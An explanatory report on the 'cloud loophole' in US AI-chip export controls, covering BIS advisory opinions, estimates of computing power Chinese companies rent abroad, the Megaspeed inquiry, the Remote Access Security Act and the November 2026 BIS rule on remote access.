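# Remote access to AI chips as a gap in US export controls

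## Why did renting an AI chip abroad not count as exporting it?

Remote access to AI chips means using them over a network without possessing them, usually as a paying customer of a cloud company. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China, largely to slow China's military modernization. For four years, those restrictions generally did not cover Chinese companies that rented the same chips in data centers in other countries, a gap often called the "cloud loophole". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, narrowed the gap with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access.

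The gap came from the way export law works. The law regulates the movement of things, and a rented chip stays where it is.

### Chips, clouds and training

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. These operations make up most of the work of training and running a neural network. Analysts often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after the H100 chip that Nvidia launched in 2022.

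Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a useful time. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. An H100 can in theory do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but in practice it does perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, one H100 would need about 3,000 years to train the model, and 16,000 of them, roughly the number Meta used, would need a little over two months. Developers want the chips in one place with fast links between them because the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly.

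Few companies own clusters of that size, and many rent them. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing power and runs its own software on it. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds managed tools, and software as a service (SaaS) supplies a finished application. IaaS matters most for training. An engineer in Shanghai can log in to a data center in Malaysia, upload code and data, run the training job and download the finished model.

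US regulators measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication followed by one addition), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. Chips typically run twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer's choice of format from distorting the comparison. For the H100 at 16 bits, 989 trillion operations a second are 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

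2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category of the control list, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of many chips.

### What an export license attaches to

BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Whether a company needs a license depends on the item, its destination, the end user who will receive it, and the end use, meaning what that person will use it for. The control list identifies items by code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which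 means it usually denies them.

The EAR cover every item in the United States, every US-origin item anywhere in the world, and many foreign-made items that rely on US technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). An H100 in a Malaysian data center is therefore still under US jurisdiction years after its sale. But the EAR require licenses for an export (sending an item out of the United States), a reexport (sending it from one foreign country to another) and an in-country transfer (passing it to a new user or use within one foreign country). Renting gave BIS none of these events to regulate, because the chip crosses no border when a customer logs in, and the cloud company keeps possession of it.

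Long before anyone was training large language models, BIS had taken the view that providing cloud services was not an in-country transfer of the hardware. One could argue that renting out a chip is such a transfer, because it gives the chip a new user.

### The three advisory opinions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that providing computational capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. It was replying to an unnamed company that had asked in October 2008 how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, an older way of pooling scattered machines. If the provider also sent the customer controlled software, or manuals that were not public, it would be exporting those.

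The company also asked whether a provider becomes the exporter of whatever its customers produce. BIS said no, because the user gets the main benefit of the transaction. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a user abroad could not be the exporter either. In the ordinary case, where a foreign customer downloaded its own results, nobody could be held responsible. BIS added that a provider need not ask about its customers' nationality.

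In 2009, the EAR already contained a restriction on remote access. A license exception called APP let companies ship certain computers without a license, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, "either physically or computationally". BIS declined to apply that condition to clouds that draw on many machines at once, because it was impossible to tell which machine a given user was on. That reasoning fits the shared clouds of 2008, but it fits poorly when a customer reserves several thousand identified chips for months, as a developer training a large model may do.

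The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with cloud companies' own staff. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS said cloud providers did not need licenses for foreign IT administrators who could see customers' controlled data, reasoning that a provider who is not the exporter cannot be a deemed exporter. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) reported that export lawyers found this hard to reconcile with the deemed export rule, which exists for cases where nothing crosses a border. It also noted that cloud users now bore the burden of compliance.

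BIS applied its 2009 reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). An inquirer had described a "cloud-based storefront", where customers use an application on the provider's server instead of downloading it, and asked whether foreign government users would need a license for certain encryption software offered that way. BIS reasoned that the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, but the software stays on the server, so there is no software export to license. BIS acknowledged that technology might be exported in the process.

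These letters let cloud companies serve foreign customers without getting a license for each one or finding out who they were. According to Latham & Watkins, the 2014 opinion let the SaaS industry grow quickly without treating each customer interaction as a potential export. Companies had little other guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was the only one of the main US export agencies to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing. BIS kept all three letters on its public list of *Advisory Opinions*, which includes no later opinion on the subject.

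The advisory opinions gave the industry limited assurance, because each addressed one set of facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might bring different obligations. The 2009 inquirer had described customers storing data or running "pre-determined programs", which is quite different from renting a supercomputer to build a new model. BIS amended the EAR for the cloud in June 2016, but the change concerned data and left the 2009 position on computing capacity in place. It allowed companies to store properly encrypted technology on foreign servers without treating the upload as an export, so long as they did not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country.

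### Four ways for a Chinese company to use the same chip

The consequences become clear when we compare the different routes by which the same H100s can reach the same Chinese company. Malaysia represents here any country that could receive the chips without a license before 19 November 2026.

| Arrangement | License needed before 19 November 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to a data center in China | Yes | China is a restricted destination |
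| Chips shipped to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2023 | The buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China |
| Chinese company rents from a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia | Generally no | Neither buyer nor destination is restricted, and the rental moves no item |
| Chinese company rents from a data center in the United States | Generally no | The chips never leave the country |

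The second row exists because BIS had already closed one way around the destination rule. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the agency's year-old chip rules, effective 17 November 2023. It also required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The requirement covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

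Exporters later asked whether that requirement still applied, because BIS had moved it to a different section of the EAR as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. In guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) described in early June, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule. The promise of non-enforcement never covered it. BIS did allow "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and servicing, until further notice, chips that had arrived contrary to the guidance, though Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that BIS did not define that term.

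The third row is the loophole itself. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces it directly to the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Wiley concludes that, before the new rule, US controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have needed a license. Shipping the chips to data centers in some third countries, including several in the Gulf, did require a license, and BIS could attach conditions to it.

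Not everyone agrees that all such deals were lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS, in issuing the November rule, made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. The older wording leaves some room for argument. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* describes the 2023 requirement as covering chips destined "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered entity. If a Malaysian firm buys chips to fill one Chinese tenant's order, the chips could be "for" the tenant or, on the reading most cloud companies would prefer, for the firm that owns them. It is much harder to argue that chips in a general-purpose cloud are "for" a Chinese customer who is one among hundreds.

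The case in the fourth row gets less attention, but the same logic applies even more clearly. The chips are on US soil, so there is no export, reexport or foreign transfer at any step.

Lawful rental is different from smuggling, although both give Chinese developers the use of restricted chips. Smuggling is a form of diversion, which means passing a lawfully exported chip to a user or country barred from having it. A broker might declare a Malaysian buyer and forward the servers to Shenzhen, or set up a shell company to hide a Chinese parent. In both cases the chip reaches a place or user for which the EAR required a license, and nobody obtained one. In a lawful rental the chip stays at its declared address with its declared owner. A rental can still be illegal if the chips were smuggled, because the EAR also forbid anyone to use or service an item knowing that it got there through a violation.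 But better policing of shipments would not stop the third and fourth arrangements, because they involve no false paperwork.

### Where the rules already touched remote users

Some restrictions did reach remote access before November 2026. The oldest regulate what people do rather than where items go. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, US persons need a license to perform any service they know will directly assist certain missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS told the 2009 inquirer that cloud computing counted as such a service, even though it was otherwise outside the EAR. BIS has since extended the section to cover support for military-intelligence users in China.

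The weakness is the word "know", because a provider with little knowledge faced low legal risk. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot ignore the obvious. But the 2009 inquirer had told BIS that a provider cannot see what application its customer is running, and BIS had just relieved providers of any need to ask about nationality.

On 13 May 2025 BIS applied the same approach to AI in a policy statement on chips used to train models. It warned that a supplier may need a license to provide chips or support to a foreign IaaS provider if the supplier knows that the provider will train a model for a company headquartered in China and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company that already had the chips could also need a license to use them for such training. Renting out chips could therefore be regulated,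 but the statement did not restrict ordinary commercial training, and a provider would rarely know in advance which models a military might later use.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone much further by treating the rental of a chip, in some cases, as a kind of transfer. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies. For certain shipments to those allies, according to a summary on JD Supra, the recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside a list of approved countries, "including through the provision of" infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) access. If the shipments' aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeded 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to give the certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) beforehand. The rule never operated,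 because BIS abandoned enforcement in May 2025. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The most detailed conditions on remote users came in a rule that loosened controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS published in January 2026, moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with the same TPP and more memory. To qualify, the exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer checks who its own customers are (its know-your-customer procedures) and show that these checks keep out military users and other barred parties. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended IaaS users that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or that belong to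 companies headquartered there. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS authorization to pass on the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users not listed in the application.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China, so from January 2026 a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data center in Malaysia. If it rented them in Malaysia from a local owner, it generally needed no license and faced none of the new screening. BIS could impose conditions on remote users in China because the sale of the chips needed a license, but the sale to the Malaysian owner involved no license to which BIS could attach those conditions.

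## How much computing power have Chinese companies rented abroad, and how?

Chinese companies rent roughly 700,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents outside China, according to the two main public estimates. Both estimates rely heavily on press reports about a few deals, because neither the cloud companies nor the US government publishes a count.

### One deal, step by step

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, that Nvidia was not allowed to sell to it. The Wall Street Journal traced the deal in late 2025, and Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer summarized its findings. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server builder in Silicon Valley. Aivres then sold 32 GB200 server racks, each holding 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat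 operates the machines, and INF Tech uses them over the network.

| Step | Owner of the chips afterwards | License needed at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells to Aivres | Aivres | No, because both companies are in the United States |
| Aivres sells to Indosat | Indosat | Generally no, because neither Indonesia nor an Indonesian buyer was restricted |
| Indosat rents to INF Tech | Indosat | Generally no, because the chips stay where they are |

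Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware, but two details make it look more questionable. Inspur, a Chinese server company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, though this minority stake did not put Aivres under the same restrictions. Indosat also bought the servers after it had found its Chinese customer. That timing is the most obvious basis for arguing that the chips were "for" a Chinese company and so needed a license under the 2023 rule.

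### The bigger tenants

China's largest technology companies have arranged much bigger rentals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company in December 2025. Tom's Hardware, again drawing on the Journal, described two projects for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The table counts one B200 (a Blackwell chip) as about 2.5 H100s, an estimate from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

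| Chinese user | Provider | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Planned, March 2026 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Agreed, December 2025 |
| ByteDance | A data center in Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200s | At least 17,500 | Under consideration, March 2026 |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 | In place, late 2025 |

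A group of investors, including the Singaporean venture firm K3 Ventures, set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder. Aolani has rented H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. By March 2026 it had about $100 million of hardware and was planning to add $2.5 billion more, again through Aivres. It was not clear who would pay for the new hardware, and the sale would have needed a license if ByteDance were the real buyer. Aolani told the Journal that its customers don't own the chips or have any claim on them, and an Nvidia spokesman said that the export rules allow such clouds "by design".

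Alibaba's use is harder to quantify. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had been steadily moving model training to data centers in Southeast Asia since April 2025, when the US tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026), which summarizes a later Journal investigation, reports that Alibaba also planned to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, Malaysia.

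The largest rental relationship may be between ByteDance and the US cloud company Oracle. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, credited this relationship with turning Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, into the world's second-largest AI hub.

Besides private companies, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

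### Two estimates of the total

The deals in the table add up to about 150,000 H100-equivalents, even including the one that ByteDance was only considering. Any larger total would have to include unreported deals or deals with no published chip count.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, uses a figure of 670,000 for the computing capacity China rents. Its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that this capacity would increase China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent. The figure comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), a post on The Substrate that tries to set a lower and an upper bound.

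King gets the upper bound by subtraction, starting with the research group Epoch AI's estimate that chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds leaves about 16 million. Removing the capacity that leading US labs use leaves about 11 million, and sorting out a mixed category of other buyers leaves about 9 million. The last figure includes all the capacity Chinese companies could conceivably rent, even what other customers are already using, so it is little help in estimating actual rentals.

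The lower bound of 670,000 comes from adding up the Chinese rentals reported in the press. King thinks the true number is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. He seems to rely on the reports a little too much, since their total leaves out unreported deals and may include plans that never went ahead.

ChinaTalk tried to allow for unknown deals and produced a median estimate of about 1,026,000, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and adds up the results. The inputs were ranges for ByteDance's Johor cluster with Oracle (the largest source of uncertainty), Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. The simulation then multiplied the total to account for undiscovered rentals. No data exist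 to determine that multiplier, so the median depends a good deal on the analyst's judgment.

The two estimates draw on much the same reporting, so they are not independent. As a separate check, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by a second analyst, estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. The result was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the total from the first article. But that figure includes chips inside China, so it would also be consistent with lower rentals and more smuggling. The analyst also acknowledged that the estimate involved a lot of guesswork.

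### Sixty percent of what?

If 670,000 is 60 percent of China's other computing power, that other computing power comes to about 1.1 million (670,000 ÷ 0.6), which is low compared with other estimates. ChinaTalk, for example, estimates that the chips in China amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents: 460,000 bought legally, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made by Chinese companies.

Smuggling probably explains the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) documents the smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the total used to calculate the 60 percent. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling, including undetected cases, would bring the total to nearly 1.9 million.

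| Base | Size, in H100-equivalents | 670,000 rented would add | 1,026,000 rented would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the 60 percent figure | 1.1 million | 60% | 92% |
| Epoch AI, legal and domestic chips | 1.2 million | 56% | 86% |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | 1.9 million | 36% | 55% |
| ChinaTalk, all chips in China | 1.8 million | 37% | 56% |

Including smuggled chips makes more sense for measuring how much rentals add to China's computing power. On that basis, rentals add between a third and a little over half, and they are still the largest single source of computing power in ChinaTalk's breakdown.

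### Reserved capacity, training and hidden owners

Rental contracts may cover more chips than Chinese companies are using. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, but some of those data centers may be unfinished, and tenants may leave some chips idle. The 36,000 chips at Aolani were still only planned when journalists wrote about them.

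It is also unclear how much of the capacity is used to train new models and how much to serve users. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can do large-scale training on these chips, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is not very convincing, because the chips that exchange data constantly are in the same building. A reader of the article made a similar objection and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also describe training specifically, but they don't give its share of the capacity.

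The split also affects the percentages, because H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which matters most in training. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving users. So rentals add less to China's capacity for serving users than the table suggests.

The hardest problem is finding out who uses a given data center. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates from satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company disclosures that a data center in Johor has 584,000 H100-equivalents, but it lists the owner of the chips as unknown. ByteDance reportedly accounts for nearly 70 percent of the business of DayOne, which runs the site, according to Parekh's summary of the Journal's reporting. If ByteDance also used 70 percent of this site, it would have about 410,000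 H100-equivalents there, more than half of King's estimate for all Chinese companies everywhere. This is only an illustration, because DayOne has other sites and ByteDance's share may be quite different at this one. Epoch AI updated its figures in October 2026, five months after King published hers, and the spring estimates may well have been too low by then.

In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). ChinaTalk asked the four major US cloud companies what share of their computing power goes to Chinese customers, and none would say.

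### Megaspeed

Nobody has publicly shown that a chip in the deals above left its declared address. The case of Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, is less clear. US officials suspect the company of helping Chinese companies get restricted Nvidia chips, possibly by renting them out, sending them to China, or both.

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore business that the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road set up in Singapore with Chinese government money, according to Tom's Hardware. The company bought up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips, again through Aivres. US officials told The New York Times that Megaspeed redirected the equipment to sites in Malaysia and Indonesia run by its subsidiary Speedmatrix.

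Whether any of this was illegal depends largely on facts that are not public, above all whether Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China and whether the company forwarded chips there. The most serious allegation is that it did forward chips. Parekh writes that the Journal saw records of Megaspeed arranging to send nearly $12 billion of chips to companies in China, but the records do not show what arrived. The sum is six times the purchases Tom's Hardware reported, so either the earlier reporting missed most of the purchases or many of the planned shipments never happened.

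The Commerce and Justice Departments outlined the investigation of Megaspeed in November 2026, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Officials noticed "suspicious activity" in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. US officials and local police also checked Megaspeed's premises in June 2025, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (CNA, 2026). The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own inquiry into possible false declarations in server purchases.

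There were no public charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China and says that Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time of the US inspection, left in August 2025. Nvidia says it works to prevent smuggling.

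Singapore filings show that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The financing is not evidence of smuggling, but it shows that a large Chinese technology company can have financial ties to the owner of the chips.

### The rush in November 2026

Nvidia started to limit its cloud partners' Chinese business before the US government acted. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Parekh reports that the ceiling for Chinese customers varied between 30 and 49 percent over time, and that Nvidia asked its partners to push out Chinese managers and investors.

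A scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's former chief executive made tougher US rules look more likely. On 12 November, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity abroad while they still could. A major Chinese cloud company had discussed whether to reserve Nvidia chips overseas, and others had asked data-center operators about doing so. Smaller labs were considering approaching the big providers in Southeast Asia. Traders in China began stockpiling restricted chips because they expected a crackdown on smuggling.

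Reuters relied on three unnamed people, who described discussions and inquiries but no signed contracts. Companies also had very little time to sign any, because the Commerce Department announced its new rule four days later and it took effect on 19 November. The rule covers existing services as well as new ones, so a last-minute reservation would not have protected a tenant for long.

Within weeks, some data-center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put related loans on hold, according to reports cited in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: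 US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may now train their models at home and use data centers abroad to serve users.

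## How do the 2024 proposal, the Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule try to close the gap?

The three measures regulate different parts of a rental. The 2024 proposal would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would let BIS require a license for remote use. The November 2026 rule, the only one in force, requires a license to supply chips to a data center that rents a lot of capacity to Chinese companies.

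| | 2024 proposal | RASA | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on | The cloud provider | The service | The chip's end use |
| Who is covered | US IaaS providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Whoever BIS chooses to cover in later rules | Chip exporters, and owners and operators of data centers abroad |
| What triggers a duty | A foreign customer has an account or trains a large AI model | Remote access to a controlled item, once BIS writes rules | Knowledge that a data center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau |
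| Status in early December 2026 | Not finalized | Passed the House, pending in the Senate | In force since 19 November |

### Identity checks at US cloud companies

The 2024 proposal began as a response to hackers who rented US servers, used them briefly and moved on before investigators could trace them. In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for the foreign customers of US IaaS providers. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 told the department to also propose requiring reports on foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two measures in one proposed rule. The orders relied on emergency powers rather than ECRA, so the department could regulate cloud companies without deciding whether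 renting out a chip was an export.

Under the proposal, each US provider would have needed a program for verifying foreign customers' identities and keeping records of them. A provider could have applied for an exemption by showing that it followed good security practices against abuse. Providers had no common practice for verifying customers, though companies that commented on an earlier notice in 2021 told the department that they normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

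A provider would also have had to report to the department when it knew that a transaction could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce was to define such models in technical terms. Until then, Executive Order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. This threshold is very high. Training Llama 3.1 405B took less than 40 percent of that many operations, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 percent. A cluster that fast would need roughly 50,000 H100s, even working on 8-bit numbers.

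Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from a US cloud company and sell it on, would have had similar duties. The US company would have had to make them verify their customers and report large training runs, and to cut off any that did not report.

Only the "special measures" could have barred a Chinese company. After an investigation, the Secretary could have prohibited or restricted the accounts of particular foreign persons with a record of using or reselling US cloud services for cyberattacks. The Secretary could also have restricted customers from a whole country where many people did so. But a Chinese developer that gave its real name and trained a commercial chatbot would normally have remained a lawful customer. The proposal would have been more useful for finding out how much computing power Chinese companies rent, which the big US cloud companies don't publish.

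Even for that purpose, the 2024 proposal had a large gap, because it covered US providers but not their foreign subsidiaries. It also left out foreign companies that run their own chips, such as Indosat and Aolani, because they do not resell a US provider's service. Some of the 2021 commenters had warned that special measures would push foreign customers toward clouds based outside the United States.

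President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require the training reports and the main basis for the obligations on resellers. Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term, remained in effect, so the Commerce Department could still finalize the identity checks and special measures. It has not done so.

### Power over the service itself

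RASA would amend ECRA, the statute that lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, by adding remote access to that list. With the 2009 advisory opinion no longer an obstacle, BIS could then require a license when a Chinese company uses a controlled chip over a network, even if the chip never moves or changes owner.

The bill would not ban any rentals by itself. BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and amounts of computing power to cover.

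The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill defines remote access broadly, as use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Senate version, S. 3519, covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Both versions would cover a Chinese lab that rents 5,000 chips to run its own training code, but only the House version could cover a Chinese company that uses a finished accounting application on the same chips.

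Managed training tools are a harder case, in between the others. A lab that trains its model with a cloud company's managed tools is buying platform as a service, even though it ends up with much the same model. A narrow reading of the Senate text would give providers a reason to relabel what they sell. The House text avoids that problem, but it would give BIS discretion over a large part of the software industry, including companies that have relied on the 2014 opinion for years. It seems easier to start with the broad definition and exempt ordinary software in the regulations than to broaden a narrow definition later.

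RASA had not become law by 4 December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the legislation "on the way". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass the same text before then. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended. Lawmakers introduced a related bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026.

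### A license that depends on the tenant

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November rule on 16 November 2026 without waiting for Congress, and the rule took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

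The main change is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when there is "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Group D:5 or Macau. The access can be direct or indirect, so using a middleman does not remove the requirement. Exporters and data centers must check who owns and controls their customers.

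For example, Indosat had already found its Chinese customer, INF Tech, when it bought the servers from Aivres. If Aivres knew that, it would now need a license for the sale, because the chips were going to a data center that would serve a Chinese company. If Indosat had instead bought the servers for Indonesian customers and signed INF Tech a year later, § 744.24 would not require a license for Aivres's sale, but it would require Indosat to get one before switching the servers to INF Tech. According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers such changes of use even when the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

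The control can also apply to other products that contain the chips. Under the usual *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product falls outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster points out that sellers cannot rely on that rule here if they know of a prohibited use.

BIS will review license applications case by case. In January 2026, it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies seeking to own advanced chips outside China. On paper, a Chinese company therefore still has a better chance of getting permission to rent H100s in Malaysia than to own them there.

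An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasoned that online retailers and social media companies do not pose the same national security threat when they use chips this way. ByteDance could benefit a good deal, since recommending videos is central to TikTok. But the exemption depends on what the chips are used for, and a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, so a data center would need some way to know which its tenant was doing.

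The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal, whoever the tenant is. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. The exemption doesn't extend to § 744.24, so Oracle could receive chips in Johor without a country license but would still need a license to rent a large number of them to ByteDance, unless ByteDance used them for recommendations.

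BIS can add countries to the list of five. It also threatened to impose import restrictions and new chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, so a government that wants AI data centers has some reason to watch who rents them.

### How much computing power fits under the threshold?

A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

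Nvidia's B200 can do about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1,125 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 1,125 × 16 = 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

The threshold is equal to between four and five of the 72-chip racks that Indosat bought. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the threshold, and the 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance at Aolani are more than 100 times. The threshold will not exempt any of the big deals that journalists have reported.

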